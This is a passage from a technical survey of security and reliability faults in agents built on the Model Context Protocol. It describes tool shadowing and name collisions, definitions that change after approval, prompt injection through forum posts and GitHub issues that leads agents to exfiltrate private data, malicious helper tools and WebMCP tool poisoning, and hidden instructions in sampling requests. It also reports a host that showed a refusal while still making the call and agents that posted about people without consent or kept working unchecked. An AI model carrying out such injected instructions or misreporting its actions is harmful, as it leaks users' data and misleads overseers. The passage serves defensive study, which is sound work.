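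Adding attacker tools had mixed effects. When they shared the legitimate tool's name and had matching arguments but an unrelated description, going from one to ten raised Qwen3.7 Max's rate from 40 to 100 percent and lowered DeepSeek V3's from 28 percent to zero. All of these figures come from a single task with one legitimate tool, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

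Li and Gao use "tool shadowing" for an attack in which the model chooses the right tool but fills in the wrong arguments. They registered a tool called `add`, supposedly for adding two numbers, and wrote in its description that the real recipient of any email was the attacker's address. When the user asked the model to send an email, it called the legitimate `send_email` tool with the attacker's address. The attack worked in most of their tests on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, but at other times displayed a refusal and made the call anyway.

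The `add` tool never runs in this attack, so it doesn't appear in the record of calls. Checking where `send_email` came from wouldn't help either, since the call goes to the genuine tool on the genuine server.

Users can also pick the wrong server before the model is involved. On npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an affix such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6 percent of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many of these packages probably come from independent developers wrapping the same service, but a malicious package would fit the same pattern.

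To keep calls from reaching the wrong tool, Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying each tool to a verified provider, for instance with signed tool lists and permanent identifiers. A signature shows who published a tool, but the host still needs a rule about which publisher should handle a request. If a company's host sends every request for company data to the company's own server, a persuasive tool description on another server can't redirect those requests. Without such a rule, the model still chooses tools by their descriptions, which can be misleading even when the tools are properly signed.

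Shen and colleagues recommend checking that tool names are unique and removing commands from tool descriptions. Removing commands would catch the instruction in `add`, but not a claim to be officially verified, which contains no command. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) tested a filter that searched for suspicious strings. A tool with a colliding name passed the filter, although a person reviewing the tools could see the collision.

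### Definitions that change after approval

A user may approve a harmless tool whose server later changes what the tool does. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The tool keeps its name and its server, so prefixes and routing tables still work as intended.

Rashidi tested this with a working client and server. The server presented a harmless definition, waited for approval and then returned a different one. The protocol did not require the client to ask for approval again, and the result was the same with servers built on three Python libraries. MCP has a message that announces a changed list, but it is meant to signal that the host's stored copy is out of date. A host can respond by fetching the new definitions and passing them to the model without asking for approval again.

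Tools can also change without a malicious author. Users often start a server with `npx`, which downloads the newest version of a package on each run if the configuration asks for the latest one. A tool's owner can change too. Li and Gao found 212 directory listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register. Another 304 pointed to the old names of renamed accounts, which redirected to the new names but were also available to register. Anyone who registered one of these names could publish different tools at an address that users already trusted.

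One fix is for the host to store a hash of each approved tool definition, which is a short fingerprint of the text that changes with even a small edit. Whenever the host fetches the tool list, it compares hashes and withholds any tool whose hash has changed until the user approves the new version. The hash has to cover the name, description and schema together. Anbiaee and colleagues suggest hashing the schema, but a server could then rewrite the description, the part that most directly influences the model, without changing the hash.

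A matching hash doesn't show that the handler is unchanged, because its code can change while the definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) therefore checks behaviour by sending a tool a set of test calls when the host first admits it, then repeating them later to compare the answers. In repeated checks on 16 servers from 22 days onward, the same seven tools gave different answers, although no recorded server version had changed.

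In a trial where another tool replaced the approved one, this check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 percent and refused 102 calls. Changed answers are hard to interpret, because one of the seven tools reported current conditions, which are supposed to change. At 69 days, a tool that lists accessible folders also gave a different answer, because the researchers' own machine had changed. The method is less suited to tools that make payments, since repeating a payment to test it would create a second one.

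Asking for approval again works only if the host can prompt the user. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source hosts and development kits and found that, by default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call and 7 prompted the user first. These figures cover approval of calls, not of tool definitions, but a host that never prompts the user would need a new prompt for changed definitions. Because correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash just as an attack does, users may see so many prompts that they stop reading them.

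When a user removes a server and returns to an old conversation, the earlier calls to its tools remain in the context. Li and Gao found that models sometimes requested a tool that was in the history but no longer in the list, and none of the four hosts checked whether it still existed. The call failed, and the model could then read the error and choose an unsuitable tool. Checking the name against the current registry prevents the useless call, but the host still has to return an error explaining the failure, and the model may then choose an unsuitable tool anyway.

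### Registration mistakes

Ordinary programming errors can cause similar symptoms. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) classifies 407 closed bug reports from projects that use MCP's Python development kit. Of its 419 labels, 19 concern registration or discovery: 16 for tools the server registered incorrectly and 3 for correctly registered tools that did not reach the client.

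In one project, the developers moved tool registration into a new class but left the old registration code in place, so the model received two entries for the version tool, much as it would in a collision between servers. In another project, the server had not declared its capabilities properly, so tools that existed in the code never appeared in the list, and calls to them failed with "Tool not found". *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes a similar report about Stripe's agent toolkit, whose tools for payment disputes were missing from MCP.

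Some of the reports involve the host or the state behind a tool. After one host update, every tool from a server failed because the host no longer accepted a type of schema. In another case, several Claude Code sessions shared a server, and some began working on a different code repository. The calls reached the right tool, which then acted on the wrong project.

Taraghi and colleagues also surveyed 41 practitioners. About 27 percent had encountered discovery and registration faults, and 6 of the 19 practitioners who rated their severity (31.6 percent) called them critical. That was the highest share for any fault type, but the ranking is weak evidence because there were few answers and incompatibility with the server's platform was close behind at 30.8 percent. The bug reports come from server projects, so a dispatcher fault like Cursor's would mostly fall outside the study.

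Developers can catch many of these mistakes before release with a simple test that starts the server, requests its list of tools and compares the result with the intended set. The test has to call `tools/list` because a tool can be in the code but missing from the list.

### What the specification requires

The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced recommendations that tool names have 1 to 128 characters from a limited set and be unique within a server. The specification marks these rules SHOULD, whereas it marks requirements MUST. That section did not address two servers that use the same name. In the official Python kit, the Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation* module checks the form of a name and returns warnings, so `send_email` passes no matter which server offers it.

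The current Model Context Protocol specification, revised in July 2026, addresses collisions between tool names. It recommends that clients, the parts of a host that connect to servers, distinguish tools that share a name, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. It advises against using the server's own name as the identifier, because two servers can have the same name. The host can assign an identifier instead.

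| Matter | Rule since July 2026 | Status | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool name on two servers | The client distinguishes the tools, for example with a prefix | Recommended | The dispatcher can still ignore the prefix |
| Server identity | The client does not rely on the server's own name to tell tools apart | Recommended | No verified identity takes its place |
| Claims about a tool's behaviour | The client distrusts annotations unless they come from a trusted server | Required | The rule covers a separate annotations field, not descriptions |
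| Contents of a server's list | The list does not depend on the connection or on earlier requests | Required | It can vary with the user's permissions and change over time |
| Order of a server's list | The server keeps the order fixed while the tools are unchanged | Recommended | The host decides how to order tools from several servers |
| Changes to the list | The server notifies clients that have subscribed | Recommended | The user need not approve the new definitions |

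The rule on the contents of the list removes one source of unexpected paths by preventing servers that follow it from adding a tool to the registry in response to the agent's call to another tool. The recommendation on order is meant to help hosts and model providers reuse stored text. It would not have prevented the fault in Cursor, where the order was stable and the host always ran the first match.

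The July revision also requires servers to state how long a client may treat a list as fresh, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. The sample reply sets this to five minutes. During that time, a host that relies on its stored copy may show the model a description that the server has already replaced, and comparing hashes would not detect the change until the host fetched the list again.

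The specification does not require hosts to store hashes or to ask for approval when a definition changes, but it recommends that a person be able to refuse any call. A hostile server can ignore the rules for servers, so protection depends mainly on the host, and most of the relevant rules for hosts are optional.

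## From 2025: chains of tools that no developer wrote

The order of an agent's tool calls can cause harm even when the agent doesn't loop, each call reaches the tool the model chose, and each tool works as documented. Researchers began to study such chains systematically in 2025, as agents combined more tools from more developers.

### Three tools that pass review

Suppose a company gives its support agent three tools. `read_records` returns private customer records, `read_forum` returns posts from the company's public forum, and `send_message` sends text to any email address. A reviewer who checks one tool at a time finds nothing wrong, because no single tool can both read the private records and send them outside the company.

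Three tools allow nine ordered pairs of calls. The rows below give the earlier call and the columns the later one.

| | then `read_records` | then `read_forum` | then `send_message` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_records` | Compare two orders | See whether others report the same fault | Send a customer their own invoice |
| `read_forum` | Find the order that a post mentions | Read the replies to a post | Tell a colleague about a complaint |
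| `send_message` | Open the next customer's case | Check for new posts | Notify a second person |

Every pair of tools has an ordinary use, so the developer can't just forbid the dangerous pair. Someone could then use a forum post to tell the model to look up a customer and email the record to an outside address. If the model obeys, it calls `read_forum`, `read_records` and `send_message`, and the record leaks.

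The order `read_records`, `read_forum`, `send_message` can leak the record too, because the record is already in the context when the agent reads the post. A rule against calling `send_message` directly after `read_records` would miss this, since the agent calls `read_forum` in between, which returns only public text. The rule has to depend on everything the agent has read so far. If the agent calls each tool once, the other four orders don't allow this attack, because the agent sends the message before it has read both the post and the record.

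The example also assumes that `read_forum` can open only the forum. If it could open any web address, the attacker would not need `send_message` and could instead have the model open an address containing the record, as in the WebPilot attack of 2023.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs used GitHub's MCP server to demonstrate that a single server can supply all three. A user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public repository, and one of the issues contained an attacker's instructions. The agent fetched data from a private repository and published it in a public pull request. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the demonstration did not rely on a bug in the server.

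That August, GitHub (2025) added a check for secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories, and called this route "a common exfiltration path". The check targets material such as credentials, so it would probably miss private information in ordinary prose.

Permission checks usually have the same limitation as the reviewer. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes systems that authorise each call separately but let the whole sequence give the agent more power than any single policy was meant to grant.

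### How a result reaches the next tool

A result can affect a later call in several ways:

- **Through the context.** The model reads a result and chooses its next tool accordingly, as with the forum post. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*, point out that MCP agents keep everything in one shared context, with no isolation between tools.
- **Through an argument.** The model copies a value from one result into the next call, as the weather agent did with the temperature.
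- **Through a file.** One tool writes a file and another reads or runs it. The second call may contain only the file's name.
- **Through shared state.** One tool changes a database record or a browser session that another tool then uses.

Programmers often trace such effects with a call graph, a diagram built from the source code that shows which functions call which others. The graph has no line between these tools because only the dispatcher calls them.

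*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a server with a command tool and a file-writing tool, each of which looks restricted or harmless by itself. The command tool refuses commands that contain certain dangerous operations, but it checks only the text of the command. If the command runs a file that the file-writing tool wrote, nothing checks the file's contents, so a forbidden operation can still run.

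Asking the user for approval may not help much either. Guo and colleagues found that agents can carry out file operations without confirmation but typically need explicit approval to run code. An agent could therefore write a file without asking, and the user would then see a request to run that file by name.

### Searching 10,121 servers for chains

Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to infer the connections that a call graph lacks. They collected servers from GitHub and four directories between April and July 2025, and after removing duplicates and servers without tools they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. SCAN-MCP analyses each server separately, in five steps:

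1. It finds the handler for each tool. A language model proposes a match, and a program checks the match against the source code. SCAN-MCP excluded 9,654 tools at this step because it could not resolve their handlers.
2. A language model summarises each handler and lists where data enters it and what sensitive operations it performs, such as writing a file or running a command.
3. For every ordered pair of different tools, the model judges whether the first tool's output or side effect could feed the second, and whether the first could create a condition that the second needs. A yes to either question adds a connection.
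4. A program searches the connections for chains that begin with untrusted input and end in an operation that affects the server or the network. A chain can have up to four tools, cannot repeat a tool, and must include at least one connection that carries data.
5. The model drafts a test with a sequence of calls, their inputs and an effect that someone could observe, such as a new file.

The model scores the pairs using only tool names and summaries, which keeps the third step cheap. A server with 22 tools has 462 pairs, and scoring each pair cost about $0.0004.

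SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of suspected flaws, of which 8,422 (31 percent) involved chains. To find out how many were real, Zha and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language, and tested the 150 reports from those servers by hand in isolated virtual machines. They confirmed 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains.

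They then ran the last tool of each confirmed chain without the earlier calls, from the same starting state. The harmful effect appeared in none of the 19 cases, even when they repeated or encoded the inputs. This control was needed because some of the "chains" could have been ordinary flaws in the last tool. Semgrep and two other scanners, which examined tools individually, reported no chains on the same servers.

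The 95 percent confirmation rate is not a reliable estimate for all 8,422 chain reports, because the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers. None of the 20 reports that the researchers checked came from servers with at least 50 tools. Those servers accounted for 30.9 percent of all chain reports.

SCAN-MCP also misses real chains. With its evidence filters turned off, it reported 96 chains in the sample, and the researchers confirmed 27, including the original 19. The filters therefore removed eight real chains along with 68 unconfirmed reports. SCAN-MCP also does not analyze chains that cross from one server to another, so it would not cover the support agent if that agent's tools came from three servers.

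In one confirmed chain, an agent using a browser-automation server opened an attacker's website, clicked its file-selection button and uploaded a private file from the user's computer. Navigation and clicking seem to affect only the browser, and uploading a selected file is normal. The maintainers of a widely used server first considered the report out of scope, but about two weeks later they changed how the server handled upload paths.

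### Sending too much without an attacker

A chain of tools can leak data even when nobody has planted an instruction. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file tool returns the whole transaction record, and the agent emails the auditor extra fields, such as the card number and security code.

They define the over-exposed data as

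D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the first tool retrieved, and D_trans is the part that reached the outside recipient. D_int is what the user meant to send, and D_nec is anything else the task required. The backslash means "except", so the formula gives the retrieved data that the agent sent even though the user didn't mean to send it and the task didn't require it. In the auditor's case, this is the card number and security code.

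AgentRaft infers connections much as SCAN-MCP does. It first checks whether one tool's output type fits another's input, then has a language model discard pairs that make no sense. It found 653 of the 720 connections in graphs that the researchers drew by hand, and added 42 false ones. AgentRaft then writes user requests meant to lead an agent along each path and records what the agent sends. Three language models vote on whether each extra field was necessary.

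In tests on four agents that the researchers built, AgentRaft reported over-exposure on 319 of 474 paths, and people confirmed 295 of those reports. The researchers then tested five existing agents with simulated data and tools. Each agent kept its own harness and instructions, but all used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the 2,337 path tests in which the agent followed the intended path, 759 (32.5 percent) exposed too much data in at least one of five requests. Of the 11,009 individual runs, 2,896 (26.3 percent) exposed too much data.

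Over-exposure occurred in 11.7 percent of runs with the Claude Code harness and 33.6 percent with the Codex harness. A developer can therefore reduce leaks without changing the model, though these figures are weak evidence of how either product behaves with its usual model. The task mattered even more, with 4.7 percent of runs affected in data analysis and 41.8 percent in social messaging.

### Tools that add themselves to a chain

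The GitHub attacker had to plant text where the agent would read it. An attacker who can get a tool into the registry can instead offer a helper for a popular tool. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting attacks cross-tool harvesting, which is collecting data that belongs to another tool's work, and polluting, which is altering another tool's input or output.

One of their examples targets a financial news tool that requires a stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple. The attacker adds a tool that converts company names to tickers, and the agent calls it just before the news tool, even when the model could supply the ticker itself. The added tool can convert the name correctly and still pass the user's query to the attacker, or it can return the wrong company's ticker. In one test run, a request about Netflix became a request about Nike. The agent still calls the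 news tool, whereas in a name collision the attacker's tool replaces the popular one.

To measure the problem, Li and colleagues built Chord, which uses GPT-4o to write two malicious helpers for a given tool, one to run before it and one to run after it. Chord tries each helper on five tasks. If a helper succeeds on fewer than three, Chord can rewrite its description and try again. The researchers tested 66 tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex collections, choosing ones that were free and fairly easy to set up.

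Chord got a helper into the sequence for 50 of the 66 tools, harvested data from 48 and polluted 45. An attack counted if it succeeded once in five attempts, a lenient standard, but many did much better. Among vulnerable LangChain tools, the median success rate for getting into the sequence was 100 percent for helpers that ran before the tool and 60 percent for those that ran after it.

In a comparison of three models, the more capable ones were easier to exploit. Llama 4 Scout added a helper to the sequence before its target in 25.9 percent of attempts, GPT-OSS-120B in 57.9 percent and GPT-4o in 75.2 percent. Llama 4 Scout often missed the relationship between the two tools or made invalid calls. Three models, all now old, can't establish a trend, but the result gives reason to doubt that better reasoning alone will solve the problem.

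Four existing defences, including a detector for prompt injection, made little consistent difference on a sample of ten tools. This makes sense because they mostly look for text or data that doesn't belong in the task, and a ticker converter is relevant to a request for company news.

### Web pages that change the tools during a task

SCAN-MCP and Chord examine sets of tools that stay fixed during a run. WebMCP, a draft standard under development at the web standards body W3C, lets a web page offer tools to an agent and change them while the page is open. A page often loads scripts from other companies, such as advertising scripts, and these can register tools too.

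In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what a malicious script could do. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash four tasks, including a shopping checkout and a driver update. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker. The table gives averages over the models and tasks.

| What the script did | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
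|---|---|---|
| Removed a tool and registered its own under the same name | 94% | 18% |
| Registered the name before the page could | 100% | 17% |
| Added a tool described as a required step | 59% | 81% |

The first two attacks replace a tool, so they resemble the name collisions on MCP servers. The attack that adds a step creates a new chain and is harder to notice, because the user usually still gets the expected result. The completion rates for replacement are low partly because of how the test was designed, since a more careful attacker could have the false tool return a believable answer.

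The attacks' success depended on timing. In a separate test, removing and replacing a tool worked every time if the script did it before the agent started, but never after the agent had fetched its first tool list. Timing mattered less for the added step, which succeeded in 82 percent of runs when it appeared early and in 28 percent when it appeared just before the final action.

Two simple defences stopped all the data leaks in the test. One rejected a second tool with the same name from a different origin, which is roughly the website that a script belongs to. The other restricted what data third-party tools could receive. The agent still called the tool the attacker intended in most attempts. Lee and colleagues used a software substitute for WebMCP instead of Chrome's own version, and they simulated the origin check.

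That check has a serious gap on real pages, because browsers treat an advertising script loaded into a page as part of the page's own origin. In a follow-up, *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), the same group had the browser issue a credential for each registered tool and require it from any script that tried to remove or overwrite the tool. This cut the success rate of such attacks from 100 percent to zero. But a malicious script can still register a name first and receive a valid credential for its own tool. The group also found that tools can stay registered after the page they were meant for has been replaced on screen, because many sites change what the user sees without reloading.

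### Whether agents follow these paths

Most of the chains in these studies are inferred, and some of the evidence suggests that agents would not often follow them. When Lee and colleagues added an unfamiliar tool with a neutral name and description, none of the three models called it. In one of AgentRaft's office scenarios, 300 requests written without the graph uncovered at most 20 percent of the 76 paths known to expose data. As with the weather agent, a model usually takes a possible path only when something prompts it to.

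When AgentRaft wrote requests for specific paths, its test agents completed the intended sequence for 2,207 of 2,370 requests, or 93 percent. Lin and colleagues designed those requests to sound like real tasks but also to reach the path, so neither this figure nor the 32.5 percent exposure rate measures how often users run into the problem.

Running a chain provides different evidence depending on whether the researchers or the model choose the calls. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorts MCP tools by whether they could bring in an attacker's text, collect private data or send it out, and tests that individual tools can do these things. SCAN-MCP's researchers ran whole sequences, which also shows that the steps work together. But they chose the calls themselves, so their 19 confirmed chains don't show that a model would choose the same order. That matters less on a server where an attacker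 can call the tools directly, a case that Zha and colleagues include. In the AgentRaft and Chord tests, the model chose the calls.

Even though a test can confirm that a path exists, it can't rule one out, because a different model or a new piece of text may change the outcome. The step that Lee and colleagues described as required fooled GPT-5.4 in 78 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 38 percent. The table of pairs already shows that a leak is possible with the support agent, so it would be unwise to wait for one in testing. The developer could remove a tool, restrict the recipients of `send_message`, or have the agent commit to its plan before it reads the forum.

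SCAN-MCP and AgentRaft both discard any path that repeats a tool, so neither would report a chain that returns to its start. AgentRaft does this partly to keep its own search from running forever. Finding unbounded loops in agent code therefore requires a different kind of analysis.

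## Loops through nested model calls, other agents and outside systems

A step counter covers only one run of one agent, so a cycle that starts a new run on each pass can continue indefinitely while every counter stays low. A new run can start when a tool's handler calls a model, when another agent sends a message, or when the agent changes something in an outside system, such as by commenting on a support ticket.

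### A handler that calls a model

A handler is ordinary code, so it can call a model and give that model tools of its own. A developer might write a research tool this way:

```python
def research(question):
    return run_agent(question,
                     tools=[search, read_page, research],
                     max_turns=20)
```

One agent can serve as a tool for another. The outer model receives a name, a description and a schema, as it does for a tool like `get_weather`, and gets text back when it calls the inner agent. This division of work is sensible because the inner agent can read thirty web pages and return one paragraph, which keeps the pages out of the outer agent's context.

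The trouble comes from the last item in the list of tools. The developer may have included `research` so that the inner agent could break up hard questions, or may have passed on the whole registry without thinking about it. Either way, this can happen:

1. The outer model calls `research` to find out why sales fell in March. The handler starts an inner agent and waits for it.
2. The inner model wants some background first, so it calls `research` to find out what happened to sales in March.
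3. The dispatcher runs the same handler again while the first call is still waiting.
4. The second handler starts a third agent, which reads a question much like the original and can make the same choice.

Step 3 is an example of re-entry, which means calling a tool or agent again before its earlier call has finished. Re-entry can be harmless. A function that calls itself, for example, is safe if each call handles a smaller problem and the code stops at the smallest one. In `research`, however, only the model judges whether the problem has become smaller.

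The inner agent usually starts with a fresh context that contains its question and tools but none of the outer history. This saves tokens, but it leaves the third model in a chain with no record that two others have already sent nearly the same question. In an ordinary loop, the model's earlier attempts are in its context.

The limit of 20 turns does not stop this, because every agent in the trace is still on its first turn and every counter stays at one, however deep the calls go. Unless the harness checks which calls are still open before it starts another, the run continues until it reaches a time limit or runs out of memory or budget.

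### How nested limits multiply

Suppose the developer allows only a fixed number of levels, and each agent has T turns. If every turn makes one nested call, the outer agent produces T model calls, the agents it starts produce T², and the agents they start produce T³. With d levels, the maximum is

T + T² + … + T^d

With 20 turns per level, two levels allow 20 + 400 = 420 model calls, and three allow 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420. Parallel calls raise the maximum further because one turn can start several inner agents. The last column of the table assumes three nested calls per turn.

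| Levels | 5 turns, one nested call per turn | 20 turns, one nested call per turn | 20 turns, three nested calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 420 | 1,220 |
| 3 | 155 | 8,420 | 73,220 |

Most runs would stay far below these worst cases. With the earlier example's 3,000 starting tokens and 500 more per step, a 20-turn run uses 155,000 input tokens, which cost $0.62 at Claude Opus 5.5's uncached price. Three full levels contain 421 such runs and cost about $261.

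Lowering the limit at each level is a clumsy fix. To keep three levels below 420 model calls in total, the developer could allow each agent only seven turns, which may be too few for the outer agent to do its job. A single budget shared by all levels works better, but the outer harness must be able to pass it to the inner ones, which is difficult when the inner agent runs on someone else's server.

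### Sampling: a server borrows the host's model

MCP supports nested model calls through a feature called sampling, which lets a server request a model response from the host while the server is handling a tool call. Sampling has been in the standard since November 2024.

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, a guide for TypeScript developers, describes an example tool called `summarize`. Its handler sends the host some text with a request for a one-sentence summary, then waits while the host runs the prompt through a model it controls and returns the response. The server needs no account with a model provider because the host's side pays for the model call.

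At first, when a Model Context Protocol server sent a sampling request to the client's model, the model could return only a response such as text and had no standard way to request a tool. The server could describe tools in the prompt and parse the answer, much as researchers did before function calling. In November 2025 the maintainers added tool definitions to sampling requests. The proposal for this change describes servers that "run their own agentic loops using the client's tokens".

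In such a loop, the server sends a prompt and tool definitions, and the host returns the model's tool calls. The server runs the tools and sends another request with the results appended, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. The agent that started the loop has made only one tool call. A server could also include `summarize` among the model's tools, which would allow re-entry within the server.

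The Model Context Protocol specification from that month recommends, but does not require, that both sides limit the number of rounds. It also recommends that a person be able to refuse any sampling request, which was the main safeguard. In the specification's example, a question about the weather in Paris and London takes two model calls, and the diagram shows the user reviewing both the request and the response for each call. At that rate, a loop of 20 model calls would require 40 reviews, and few people would do them all carefully.

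Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated three abuses of sampling on one coding assistant. The group built a server that offered a code summariser and worked as advertised, but also added hidden instructions to its sampling requests:

- **Using up the user's quota.** The model wrote a long piece of fiction along with the summary. The user's account paid for both, but the assistant displayed only the summary.
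- **Changing later replies.** The model included an instruction in its answer. The answer became part of the conversation, and the model followed the instruction on later turns.
- **Calling another tool.** The model wrote a file that the user had not asked for and mentioned this only in the middle of the summary.

The first abuse worked so well partly because this assistant condensed tool results before displaying them. Unit 42 notes that other hosts might have shown the extra text. The demonstration shows that a user can pay for nested model output without seeing it. None of the three demonstrations was a loop, but a server that repeated such a request could run up a much larger bill. Unit 42 recommends limiting how often a server can make sampling requests and how many tokens each kind of operation can use.

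### The July 2026 revision

The maintainers deprecated sampling in the July 2026 revision, which means that it still works but new software should not adopt it. Their proposal, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gives three main reasons:

- A correct implementation is complex, because it needs human approval, model selection, security measures and support for tool loops.
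- Few hosts had adopted sampling since 2024.
- Servers can call a model provider directly.

The proposal also calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features it deprecates, because attackers can use it for prompt injection and data theft. The proposal does not mention runaway loops as a reason.

Sampling is still in the final text of the specification. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers cannot remove it before the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Connections that use an older revision can keep using the older method.

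The July revision also changed how sampling works. A server can no longer send the host a request of its own and wait for the answer. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes the replacement. For `summarize`, it works as follows:

1. The host sends the tool call to the server.
2. The server returns an interim result that contains a prompt for the host's model. This ends the first request.
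3. The host runs the prompt through its model.
4. The host sends the original tool call again, with a new identifier and the model's response attached.
5. The server returns the summary or another interim result.

This gives the host more control, because the server can't continue until the host sends the call again. If the user declines, the host can do nothing, and no handler is left waiting. But the specification sets no maximum number of rounds and explicitly allows a server to return interim results repeatedly. The agent's turn counter doesn't increase during these rounds, because the model that made the original call is still waiting for a single result.

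Some of these rounds don't need a model or a user. An interim result can consist solely of a string that records the server's progress, and the host may then retry immediately. If a server always returned such a string, a host that doesn't limit retries could keep retrying forever.

A programming error could have a similar effect. If a faulty host keeps leaving out information the server needs, the specification recommends that the server ask for it again instead of returning an error. It also recommends that the progress string expire after a short time, but this doesn't limit the number of rounds because the server can issue a new string each time.

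The new method also makes re-entry harder to detect. Each request ends before the next one begins, so a host that looks only for open requests will find none, even though the tool hasn't finished its work. The host has to record that the repeated requests belong to one call by the model in order to recognise that the tool is calling itself.

*Sampling* (2026), the current page on the feature in the Model Context Protocol specification, still recommends that both sides limit tool loops and that hosts limit the rate of requests. It advises existing servers to call a model provider directly instead. In the TypeScript example, this changes one line of the handler, and the rest works as before.

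| | Sampling before July 2026 | Sampling since July 2026 | Direct call to a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The host's side | The host's side | The server's operator |
| How the handler gets a response | It waits for the host | The host repeats the tool call | It asks the provider |
| What the host can count | Sampling requests | Interim results and repeated calls | The original tool call only |
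| Who can limit the nested loop | The host or the server | The host or the server | Mainly the server |

A server that calls a model directly, rather than through sampling, doesn't use the user's model quota, but the host can't see its nested model calls. The server can still run an agent whose tools include the tool that started it, and the host would detect only that one call was taking a long time. The host could set a time limit, but it couldn't count the inner turns or prompt the user about them.

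Tracing may restore some of that view. The July revision sets standard field names for passing a trace identifier with each request. According to the maintainers' Model Context Protocol announcement, a trace can then follow a tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. This works only if every program along the way passes on the identifier, and a trace can record a loop but not stop it.

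### Agents that keep answering each other

Two agents can form a cycle without either calling the other as a tool. If each agent's harness starts a run whenever a message arrives, one agent's reply starts a run of the other, whose reply starts the first again. Each run may take only one or two turns and finish normally.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could exchange messages in this way. They set up the agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and gave them email accounts, persistent memory, and access to the command line and the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The study reports individual cases, so it can show that failures are possible but not how common they are.

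The work on loops began when two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop.

A researcher who owned neither agent asked Ash and Flux to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During that time, the agents designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a background job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

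The researcher had told the agents to hold an endless conversation, so the case is weak evidence that agents fall into such loops by themselves. The exchange also used few tokens, under 7,000 a day. In one of the collections of coding sessions described earlier, the median step resent about twice as many tokens as the whole exchange used. Still, someone other than the owner had started open-ended work at the owner's expense, and neither agent ended it.

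An agent may also be unable to end a conversation. Ash had named several researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them pressed it for increasingly drastic amends. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. Its announcements were only text and did not stop the harness from starting a new turn for each message. Two such agents could keep replying to each other's goodbyes.

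Other researchers have found loops between agents in more conventional systems. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues that found circular exchanges and token-consuming spirals across seven multi-agent frameworks. Its failure taxonomy, MAST, has separate categories for repeating steps and for failing to recognise that a task is complete.

The distinction is useful because repetition alone is a poor warning sign. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and found that those using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 percent of successful runs and 59 percent of failed ones.

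Agents can also get stuck waiting for each other. A practitioner surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reported circular task dependencies. For example, a planning agent might wait for a reviewer's approval while the reviewer waits for a finished plan. Depending on their harnesses, the two might stall silently or keep sending each other requests. A message limit would end the repeated requests, but a time limit is needed to end a silent stall.

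### An agent's own output starts it again

A loop can also pass through a system that contains no model at all. Suppose a company wants an agent to respond to every change in its support tickets:

1. A customer edits a ticket, and the ticket system sends a notification to the company's harness.
2. The harness starts the agent with the ticket's text.
3. The agent calls `add_comment`, reads the result and finishes after two turns.
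4. The comment changes the ticket, so the ticket system sends another notification.

If each pass takes a minute, the agent adds 1,440 comments a day. Every run succeeds, uses two turns and leaves no call open, so this is a cycle without re-entry. Neither a turn limit nor a check for open calls would stop it. The same thing can happen if a commit starts an agent that makes another commit, or if an agent replies to an automatic email acknowledgement.

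Ignoring changes made by the agent's own account prevents the loop in the ticket example, but not a longer one in which the agent commits code, a testing service opens a ticket about a failed test, and the ticket starts the agent again. The rule doesn't apply there because the testing service's account made the last change. To catch this longer loop, the harness would need some record linking the ticket to the commit that led to it.

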